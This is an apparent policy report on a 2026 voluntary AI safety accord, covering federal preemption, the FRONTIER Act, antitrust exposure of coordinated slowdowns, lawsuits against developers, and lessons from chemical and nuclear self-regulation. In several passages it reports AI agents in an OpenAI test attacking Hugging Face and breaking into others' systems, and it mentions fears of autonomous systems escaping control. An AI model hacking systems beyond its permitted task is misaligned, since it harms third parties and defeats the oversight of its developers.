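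The federal government has tried to weaken the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' requirements remain in force unless a court or Congress removes them. The accord does not change those requirements either, so signing it at the White House does not exempt a company from Illinois law.

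### The FRONTIER Act and the stalled Senate talks

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two months before the accord. It would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and would place more duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and publish a redacted audit report.

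The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a federally licensed "independent verification organization". This organisation would judge whether the company's precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A weak control that works as designed could therefore satisfy the accord's auditor but fail under the bill.

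Under the bill, a developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, provisionally for 45 days or by a final order for 90 days, and violating that order could cost $10 million a day. A risk qualifies as catastrophic only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that reads a hosting firm's files would fall far short of that threshold, although its developer might have to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department.

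The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties of their own on frontier developers in areas it covers, and its sponsors named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

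The second change is that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. The bill was still with a House committee in September and must start again if it does not pass before the old Congress ends. Democrats could pass a similar bill in the House, but they would need some Republican support in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

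*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on the morning of the signing, reported that talks had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. Some accounts say that a single senator blocked a bill on mandatory safety reviews that day, but this claim should be treated with caution. The two accounts could both be true, because one senator can stop the Senate from passing a different bill by unanimous consent. However, such an objection only prevents the faster procedure, and it would not explain why the two parties had failed to agree on a text.

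### Why slowing down together may be illegal

The accord's legal weakness protects its signatories from claims that they failed to do enough, but their cooperation could still violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which the Supreme Court interprets as unreasonable restraints. A claimant must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably limited competition. Private claimants must also show that the loss of competition harmed them, and they can recover three times their damages.

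Courts automatically condemn some agreements among rivals, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight argues that the choice between these tests would decide the outcome for a pacing agreement among developers.

Such an agreement may count as a restriction of output because AI companies compete to produce better models. If four developers agree to release new models half as often, subscribers wait longer for improvements that a rival would otherwise have offered sooner. Holland & Knight find similar problems with joint limits on computing power for training, or on the use of AI to improve AI.

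A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because in its view Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could argue that a slower release schedule improves the product itself, since customers also want models that don't break into other people's computers. For that defence to work, a court would have to accept the improvement as a benefit to competition, and the engineers lost with a fairly similar argument.

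Antitrust law leaves much more room for cooperation on safety research than for a joint slowdown. According to Holland & Knight, a court would see a promise to invest jointly in safety while each company sets its own timetable very differently from a promise to slow down together. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers joint safety tests and the sharing of threat information lawful. Former enforcers Álvaro Bedoya of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department agree that companies don't need an exemption to collaborate on safety.

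### The class action against four developers

On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the signing, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent paying users across the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. They treat the essay as an offer and the approving messages that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the same day as acceptance. Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay was published.

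The plaintiffs claim that subscribers will get less for their money if models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They object to a private arrangement among rivals, not to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving agreements between profit-seeking companies control the precautions.

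The defendants' best reply is probably that no agreement existed. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar conduct by rivals is not enough on its own. "Dario is right" can express an opinion without committing SpaceXAI to anything. None of the messages set a release date or a limit on training. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests it had its own reasons for slowing down.

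Two public statements complicate that defence. Amodei wrote that the government should issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, so the plaintiffs can argue that he knew of the legal risk. The defendants can answer that he was asking for permission and had not yet gone ahead. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs may read this as readiness to coordinate without legal protection, but he could also have meant safety work that OpenAI could do alone.

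The subscribers would also have to prove their loss. They sued six days after the essay was published, before any slowdown could have shown up in the products, and they would need to compare the models they received with better ones the companies might otherwise have built. Seeking a court order against future coordination would avoid some of that difficulty, because they would need to show a threatened loss rather than measure a past one.

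In the first procedural dispute, SpaceXAI tried to split off from the lawsuit and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms of use, usually with a ban on class actions, so each user has to bring a small claim alone. Koenig (2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed the move in late October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself in November.

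That ruling matters in practice because each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the harm the conspiracy causes, including harm to other members' customers. A ChatGPT subscriber who never agreed to SpaceXAI's terms could still bring a claim against SpaceXAI. The ruling does not settle whether the four companies made an illegal agreement, and the court has yet to decide whether the subscribers may sue as a class.

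### How far the antitrust argument reaches the accord

The lawsuit does not challenge the accord, which did not exist when the plaintiffs filed it. The accord also contains nothing like the alleged deal. Under the accord, a company can appoint an auditor and a board committee without asking its rivals, and it can train and release models as fast as before. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not defendants.

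The promise to "meet regularly" and set standards is riskier, as Crowell & Moring point out, though how risky depends on what the companies agree at those meetings. A standard barring auditors from holding shares in the developer would hardly affect competition. But if the companies agreed not to release a model until an auditor had had it for ninety days, all six would face the same minimum delay. None would have to fear a rival launching sooner, and a claimant could describe the rule as in effect a pacing agreement.

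The companies could also face antitrust risk from the information they share. To discuss how long an audit takes, they might reveal launch dates or the size of planned training runs, and each could then adjust its own plans without any explicit deal. The risk would be greater if the companies really were "grading each other's homework," as Musk suggests, because rivals would see details of one another's unreleased models. Using independent auditors avoids much of that problem.

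Excluded competitors might also complain. Six large companies can afford audits that a start-up cannot, and a standard based on their own methods could make a rival look unsafe just for using different ones. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after volunteers with ties to a manufacturer used the society's boiler-safety code to discredit a competitor's device. Courts usually judge safety standards under the rule of reason, looking closely at who wrote them and whether outsiders had a fair chance to object. The accord does not provide for outsiders at the meetings.

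The signatories can reduce these risks by publishing their standards, inviting others to comment and leaving each company free to depart from them. But voluntary standards are safe under antitrust law partly because they bind nobody, so legal caution may keep the meetings from making the accord less vague.

### Exemptions, letters and lobbying

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, and members that promptly notify the government risk only ordinary damages instead of triple damages. A joint laboratory for alignment research could qualify, but the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts what members research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would. The Act also covers bodies that develop standards through open and balanced procedures,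 but not the companies that take part in them, so six companies meeting in private would struggle to use that protection.

Federal guidelines from 2000 gave research more protection. Under them, a research joint venture was presumed lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it, and most collaborations below 20% of the market were treated as harmless. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The think tank ITIF describes these provisions in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) and wants the agencies to restore them. The accord's signatories would have had trouble meeting the market-share test anyway, since they include most of the leading American developers. Whether they had three capable rivals would depend on how a court counted Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese laboratories.

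Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan in detail to the Justice Department before carrying it out and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The signatories could submit a draft audit standard, for example. The letter would not stop subscribers from suing, and the department may change its mind later.

Trump's signature on the accord does not provide antitrust immunity. Legal 500 calls it a paradox that his government brought companies together to regulate themselves while some of them faced a lawsuit for allegedly agreeing on voluntary standards. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies tried a similar defence, arguing that officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up prices. The Supreme Court held that approval by officials gave no protection unless Congress had authorised it. Congress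 has authorised something similar in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but the accord does not invoke it. Under that section, the President can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and participants gain an antitrust defence if they follow its procedures on approval and monitored meetings.

Congress could also write a new exemption. Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record, on collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks". It borrows its definition of antitrust laws from a 2015 statute that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. That suggests the amendment would protect collaboration on AI security in a similar way, though not necessarily agreements to slow development.

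The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly petition the government, even for rules that would hurt other competitors. All six signatories could therefore lobby together for a statute that delayed every new model by ninety days, but they could not safely adopt the same delay by private agreement while they waited for Congress to act.

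### The nonprofits' suit

Four advocacy groups are seeking a much harsher limit, a court order to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. Existing chatbots would stay available. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's company, by then reported as SpaceXSI, in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026.

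The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and draws its standards from other laws. According to Tom's Guide, their complaint alleges that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. This resembles a public nuisance claim, the kind traditionally brought against a factory that poisons a river. The groups point to the reported cyberattacks and warn that more autonomous systems could escape human control.

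The companies' own warnings make this case harder to defend. Amodei has said publicly that AI development could go badly wrong and that safety measures need time to catch up, while his company continues to build more capable systems. A company that has predicted a danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The accord could be used against the signatories in the same way, because they acknowledged in it that frontier developers need controls to prevent unintended hacking. Still, warning of a danger does not prove that continuing development is unlawful, and the companies can present both the warnings and the accord as evidence that they take the danger seriously.

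The groups must also show standing, which under this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the conduct. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test if it diverted staff and resources to counter a threat to its mission, which gives the groups an argument. They must then persuade a judge to halt five companies' work because of attacks that have so far damaged computer systems, and to define what counts as a "new model". An order for audits or a ban on certain tests would be much easier to write and supervise.

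Four of the five defendants are also fighting the subscribers' antitrust case, which accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The two claims are legally compatible because a company that pauses on its own, or because a judge orders it to, has made no agreement with a rival. If the nonprofits won, the companies would have to stop together, and the Sherman Act would not prevent it.

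## How earlier joint pledges were kept

Courts could enforce very little of the accord, so the companies' record on earlier pledges is probably the best guide to how they will treat this one. All of them accepted the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI, then a new company, also made the White House commitments of 2023.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all sixteen companies that eventually made the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its models. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the points. The whole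 team settled the disagreements by discussion, and many of them came from unclear wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, probably because the software company Palantir has zero points in their text but full marks in their table. In either version, most companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many companies earned those points only because they do not make models that generate either.

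Two of the indicators resemble parts of the accord. All five accord signatories in the study earned the point for letting outsiders try to make their models misbehave. Only Google earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team. That point required documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The accord's second layer also uses the verb "empower", and in 2024 the other four signatories in the study could not show that they had done something similar.

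These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did, so the average does not mean that companies kept 53% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details secret. The scoring could also be too generous. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

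It is also hard to know how much the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' practices before 2023, so they cannot tell which efforts were new. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. The first group had slightly more time to act, but the researchers suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

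### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework. The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). Twenty companies had joined by November 2025, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Some may have published one since then.

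All six accord signatories have a framework, though xAI had only a draft in February 2025. It planned to finish the document within three months and took about six.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve published frameworks using 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored poorly, which may be natural for a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. A more serious problem for anyone relying on the commitments is that they are vague. Stelling and colleagues found it hard to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

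The same difficulty arises in disputes over late and missing safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the company said it was keeping them. Google had called the first release "experimental", so the dispute was partly about when a model counts as released. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a report in July 2025 and added one the following month, after researchers at rival companies had complained publicly.

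The accord would not settle such arguments, since it leaves both the models it covers and the publication of reports to each company.

A company can also avoid breaching its framework by changing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for a July 2026 scorecard said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Because companies choose their own thresholds, a developer may not break any specific promise by raising a threshold shortly before its model reaches it.

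### Grades for current practice

The newest independent scorecard of company practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using American letter grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, or C+, on a scale where an A+ is 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01.

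Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, Axios reported. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported in December that Meta had earned some of the worst grades for existential safety in the previous edition. A company's position can therefore change noticeably within a year.

The best grades were a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance and accountability. No company got more than a C+ for assessing risks. The panel gave its lowest grades for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI at or beyond human level. The best grade there was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. The accord asks mainly for governance, where the leading companies were already comparatively strong.

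The panel judged companies by its own idea of good practice, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke a promise. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, and readers who reject that aim may dispute its choice of indicators. A comparatively good grade does not guarantee safe conduct either. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, according to the institute. Four days after Axios reported the grades, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests began their attack on Hugging Face.

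### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

No one can measure how much harm AI pledges prevent, because the pledges are too recent and developers' controls are too well hidden. Researchers know more about the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

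The programme contained more than 100 management practices. One of its codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check these reports. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so during the programme's first decade.

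King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted. Without this adjustment, the members, which were mostly large companies, would have looked dirtier simply because large plants emit more.

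Members were dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly, though the second finding is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

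The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in those ten years. A member could truthfully advertise its progress, and the public could easily have credited Responsible Care for the decline. The comparison with non-members casts doubt on that explanation, but no such comparison exists for the AI pledges.

King and Lenox suggest that polluting companies had a particular reason to join. Membership improved their reputation, and outsiders could not tell a company that had reorganised its plants from one that had only signed up. After joining, a company faced less pressure to improve. The association later required members to get outside certification.

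### The nuclear industry's peer inspections

American nuclear utilities had a similar crisis in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. By 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

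Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain why utilities took these inspections seriously. His title echoes a utility chief executive's remark to his peers that each plant owner was a hostage of every other. Utility executives believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, including the well-run ones.

INPO used this fear to put personal pressure on utility executives. In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, Taylor and Wolak (2012) quote an executive's account, from Rees's book, of what the executive called "management by embarrassment". At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed everyone the grades of each utility by name. Those with the top grade got praise and a plaque, while those with the lowest grades had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems in front of their peers.

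The written inspection reports were less frank. INPO originally sent them to the whole industry, and its inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about the consequences. It later gave each report only to the plant's owner, which James Ellis, who led INPO at the time, said made discussions more open. This suggests a drawback of having AI companies publish their audits in full, since an auditor may write more honestly for a small audience. INPO avoided much of the problem by keeping the details confidential while still showing the grades to every chief executive.

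Embarrassment did not always work. Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO's criticism of its Peach Bottom plant through repeated inspections, a stern letter and a private meeting. INPO then formed an industry panel, whose harsh verdict led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out the reforms. INPO was not acting alone, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had ordered the plant to shut down in 1987.

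The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every nuclear utility joined, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with. Taylor and Wolak report that the plants produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown also fell after Three Mile Island, most of all at the plants where it had been highest. But during the same period the NRC changed its oversight, companies merged, and new pricing rules rewarded plants that ran reliably. The case for INPO's methods therefore depends largely on the accounts of people who took part.

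### Which of INPO's conditions the accord meets

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company | The company itself | Inspectors from outside the company | An internal team and an auditor the company chooses |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | The owner gets the report, and all chief executives see the grade | The company's board committee |
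| What failure can cost | Expulsion, never used | Higher insurance rates, managers' jobs, action by the regulator | No stated penalty |
| Number of members | About 180 | 26 utilities in 2010 | Six |
| Competition among members | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited | Intense |

The external auditor is the accord's clearest advantage over the original Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and impose sanctions. The accord's auditor may be well informed, depending on what access the company allows, but cannot impose sanctions. The other parts of the accord resemble the chemical codes, because they require companies to set up and staff functions without specifying the results those staff must achieve.

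The accord gives executives no way to see how their company compares with the others. The signatories could make these comparisons at their regular meetings, but AI developers can share much less than nuclear utilities could. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, explains that the utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. The signatories would be exposing unreleased products to their closest competitors.

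The accord is weakest on the consequences of failure. A nuclear plant cannot run without a federal licence, and INPO twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Ellis adds that utilities effectively had to join INPO and that insurance rates helped to hold them to account. An American AI developer does not need a federal licence to train a model, and the accord gives insurers no role. The official inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster considered INPO a useful example for oil companies. However, its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, and that government could not do the job alone.

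Whether the six companies are "hostages of each other" is harder to judge. In the chemical industry, one company's disaster had damaged the reputation of all the others, yet members still did not improve faster than non-members. Chemical companies expected to survive a rival's accident, while nuclear utilities feared that an accident at another utility would put them out of business. AI developers are so far closer to the chemical companies. The attack on Hugging Face brought political pressure on all of them, but Anthropic and Google could still sell their models, and an accident at one developer could even send customers to another. A much worse accident, or a law that required every developer to hold a government licence, would give them stronger reasons to watch one another.

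The small number of signatories should help, since six companies can watch one another more easily than 180 can. But this advantage is limited because Amazon, Microsoft and all foreign developers remain outside the accord, whereas every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO.

### The case that pledges change practice before law does

Defenders of voluntary pledges can object that INPO is an unfair standard because it worked alongside a regulator with the power to close plants, and Congress has not created one for AI. On their view, a pledge should be judged by whether it improves what companies do in the years before a law is passed.

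The 2023 commitments offer some support. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly, although no statute required it. Wang and colleagues also note that the companies' commitments remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the sixteen companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government.

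The Seoul commitments probably changed more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says inspired the Seoul text. Nine other companies, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote theirs afterwards. Some might have done so anyway, but the pledge gave them all the same task and a deadline.

Frameworks have also affected how developers release models. Most contain "if-then" commitments, under which a company takes stronger precautions if a model shows a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers said new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make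 biological weapons. This is good evidence that a voluntary rule can change a product, but weaker evidence that joint pledges can, because Anthropic had written its first framework before the Seoul summit.

Nvidia's framework sorts models into five levels of risk. At the highest level, an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed assessment. The accord requires a committee of the board, so Nvidia may have to give its directors a responsibility that its framework did not.

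Voluntary measures can also serve as drafts for legislation. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to adopt a safety framework, implement it and give it to the EU's AI Office. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have done so too. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) points out that it had much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990. Those rules require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a catastrophic accident would look like and write a plan to prevent one. But the industry developed its programme while Congress was debating the law, so it may have been responding to the threat of regulation.

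Defenders can also point to King and Lenox's finding that the chemical industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and that most of the acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care. One possible reason is that the programme drew attention to the companies that had not joined. If the accord had a similar effect, journalists and large customers would start asking Amazon and Microsoft who audits their models.

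The most encouraging study for the accord's auditors concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those certified under the standard became better at complying with environmental law. Certification was voluntary, but a facility had to pass an outside audit, which Responsible Care did not require at the time. The researchers could also measure success by legal compliance, which did not depend on what facilities reported about their own intentions.

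The drafters of the EU code could compare the published frameworks and copy the parts that seemed to work. Lawmakers who want to build on the accord may have no such documents, so Congress might copy the four layers into a statute without knowing whether any had worked.

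## What signing the accord tells an observer

Until the companies publish evidence about their controls, outsiders have little to judge them by except their signatures. The easier it was for a company with poor controls to sign, the less a signature reveals. In the chemical industry, polluting companies had good reason to join Responsible Care, and membership did not show that a company's plants were clean.

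### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can hold them to it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a sender who knows something relevant to a decision the receiver has to make. Such messages can be informative in their model if both sides want similar things. A passenger, for example, has no reason to give a taxi driver the wrong address. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer the messages become, and beyond a certain point the receiver learns nothing.

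The companies share only some of the public's interests. Neither side wants an agent to break into a hospital's network, so the accord's hacking clause probably reflects the signatories' real concerns. But every developer wants people to think its controls are good, whether or not they are, so a promise of "robust internal controls" is very weak evidence that a developer has them.

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how people can prove a hidden quality by doing something that would not be worthwhile for people who lack it. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able students find a degree easier to finish. If the higher salary is worth the effort only to them, a degree identifies them, even if the course taught them nothing useful. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* applies the idea to economic sanctions.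 Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so imposing them shows that its government cares about the dispute.

For the accord, the hidden quality is whether a company is careful, meaning that it would keep good safety controls even if nobody were watching. A costly signal separates careful companies from careless ones only if:

cost to a careful company < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless company

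A careful and a careless company will both send a signal if its cost is below the benefit for both, and neither will if its cost is above the benefit for both. The difference in cost between the two companies therefore matters more than the size of the cost. A $50 million gift to a safety charity costs both companies the same amount, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the gift alone.

Signing the accord required very little of the six companies, and they all signed the same text. The essayist Rob Henderson points out that clothes cannot signal wealth if everyone wears the same outfit. Similarly, an observer cannot tell from the signatures which of the six has better controls.

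### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. The observer expects every careful company to sign the accord, and 90% of careless ones. Once the developer signs, the probability that it is careful is:

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

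The signature raises the estimate from 50% to 53%. The table compares this with the effect of a costlier act, such as postponing a profitable model until an outside evaluator approves it.

| Act | Careful companies that do it | Careless companies that do it | Estimate if the company does it | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the accord | 100% | 90% | 53% | 0% |
| A costlier act | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

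A figure as high as 90% is plausible because careless companies also had reasons to sign. The Hitavada quoted Pichai as saying that "the President has asked us as an industry to step up", and a company that wants federal contracts or favorable rules would find it awkward to refuse.

The 0% follows from the assumption that every careful company signs. But a careful company might not sign because of legal advice, or because nobody asked it to, so it would be unfair to apply the 0% to Amazon or Microsoft. If just 5% of careful companies didn't sign, the estimate after a refusal would be 33%.

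Other evidence can easily outweigh a signature. Suppose 30% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones have an AI agent that breaks into someone else's system in a given year. An observer who thought a company was 53% likely to be careful after it signed would lower that to 36% after such an incident. Marcus made a similar point. According to Nautilus, he described a "split screen reality", with executives asking for trust on one side and daily news about OpenAI's failures on the other.

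### Which layers would be costly to fake

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The classification comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

- Tying hands means making a public promise that costs something only if the company breaks it.
- Sunk costs come at the start, and the company cannot recover them. Building a test facility is an example.
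- Installment costs fall due later, like the cost of continuing checks on a model.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can offset them over time. Research into models that are easier to interpret is expensive, for example, but may later make faults cheaper to find.

By signing, the companies committed themselves on all four layers. The main risk of breaking the promise, as Mehta told WBOI, is that the FTC could bring a deception case. That risk arises only if someone notices the breach and can show that the promise was broken, which is difficult because the wording is vague.

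The first layer, internal controls, has sunk costs to build and installment costs to run. A developer that monitors every agent pays for staff and computing power for as long as the agents operate. Outsiders do not see this spending, so it cannot help them tell a careful developer from a careless one.

A careless company could fake the internal checking team by renaming a group it already has. It would give up much more by publishing a rule that the team can stop a launch, and more still by letting the team stop one. A company can have people who look for problems and still not act on what they find. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing.

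The external audit would be the hardest layer for a careless company to fake, but only if bad results become public. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit costs $20 million, being believed is worth $100 million, and a damning public report would do $500 million of damage. A careful company with a 5% chance of such a report faces an expected cost of $45 million. A careless company with a 60% chance faces $320 million, so it would not hire an auditor.

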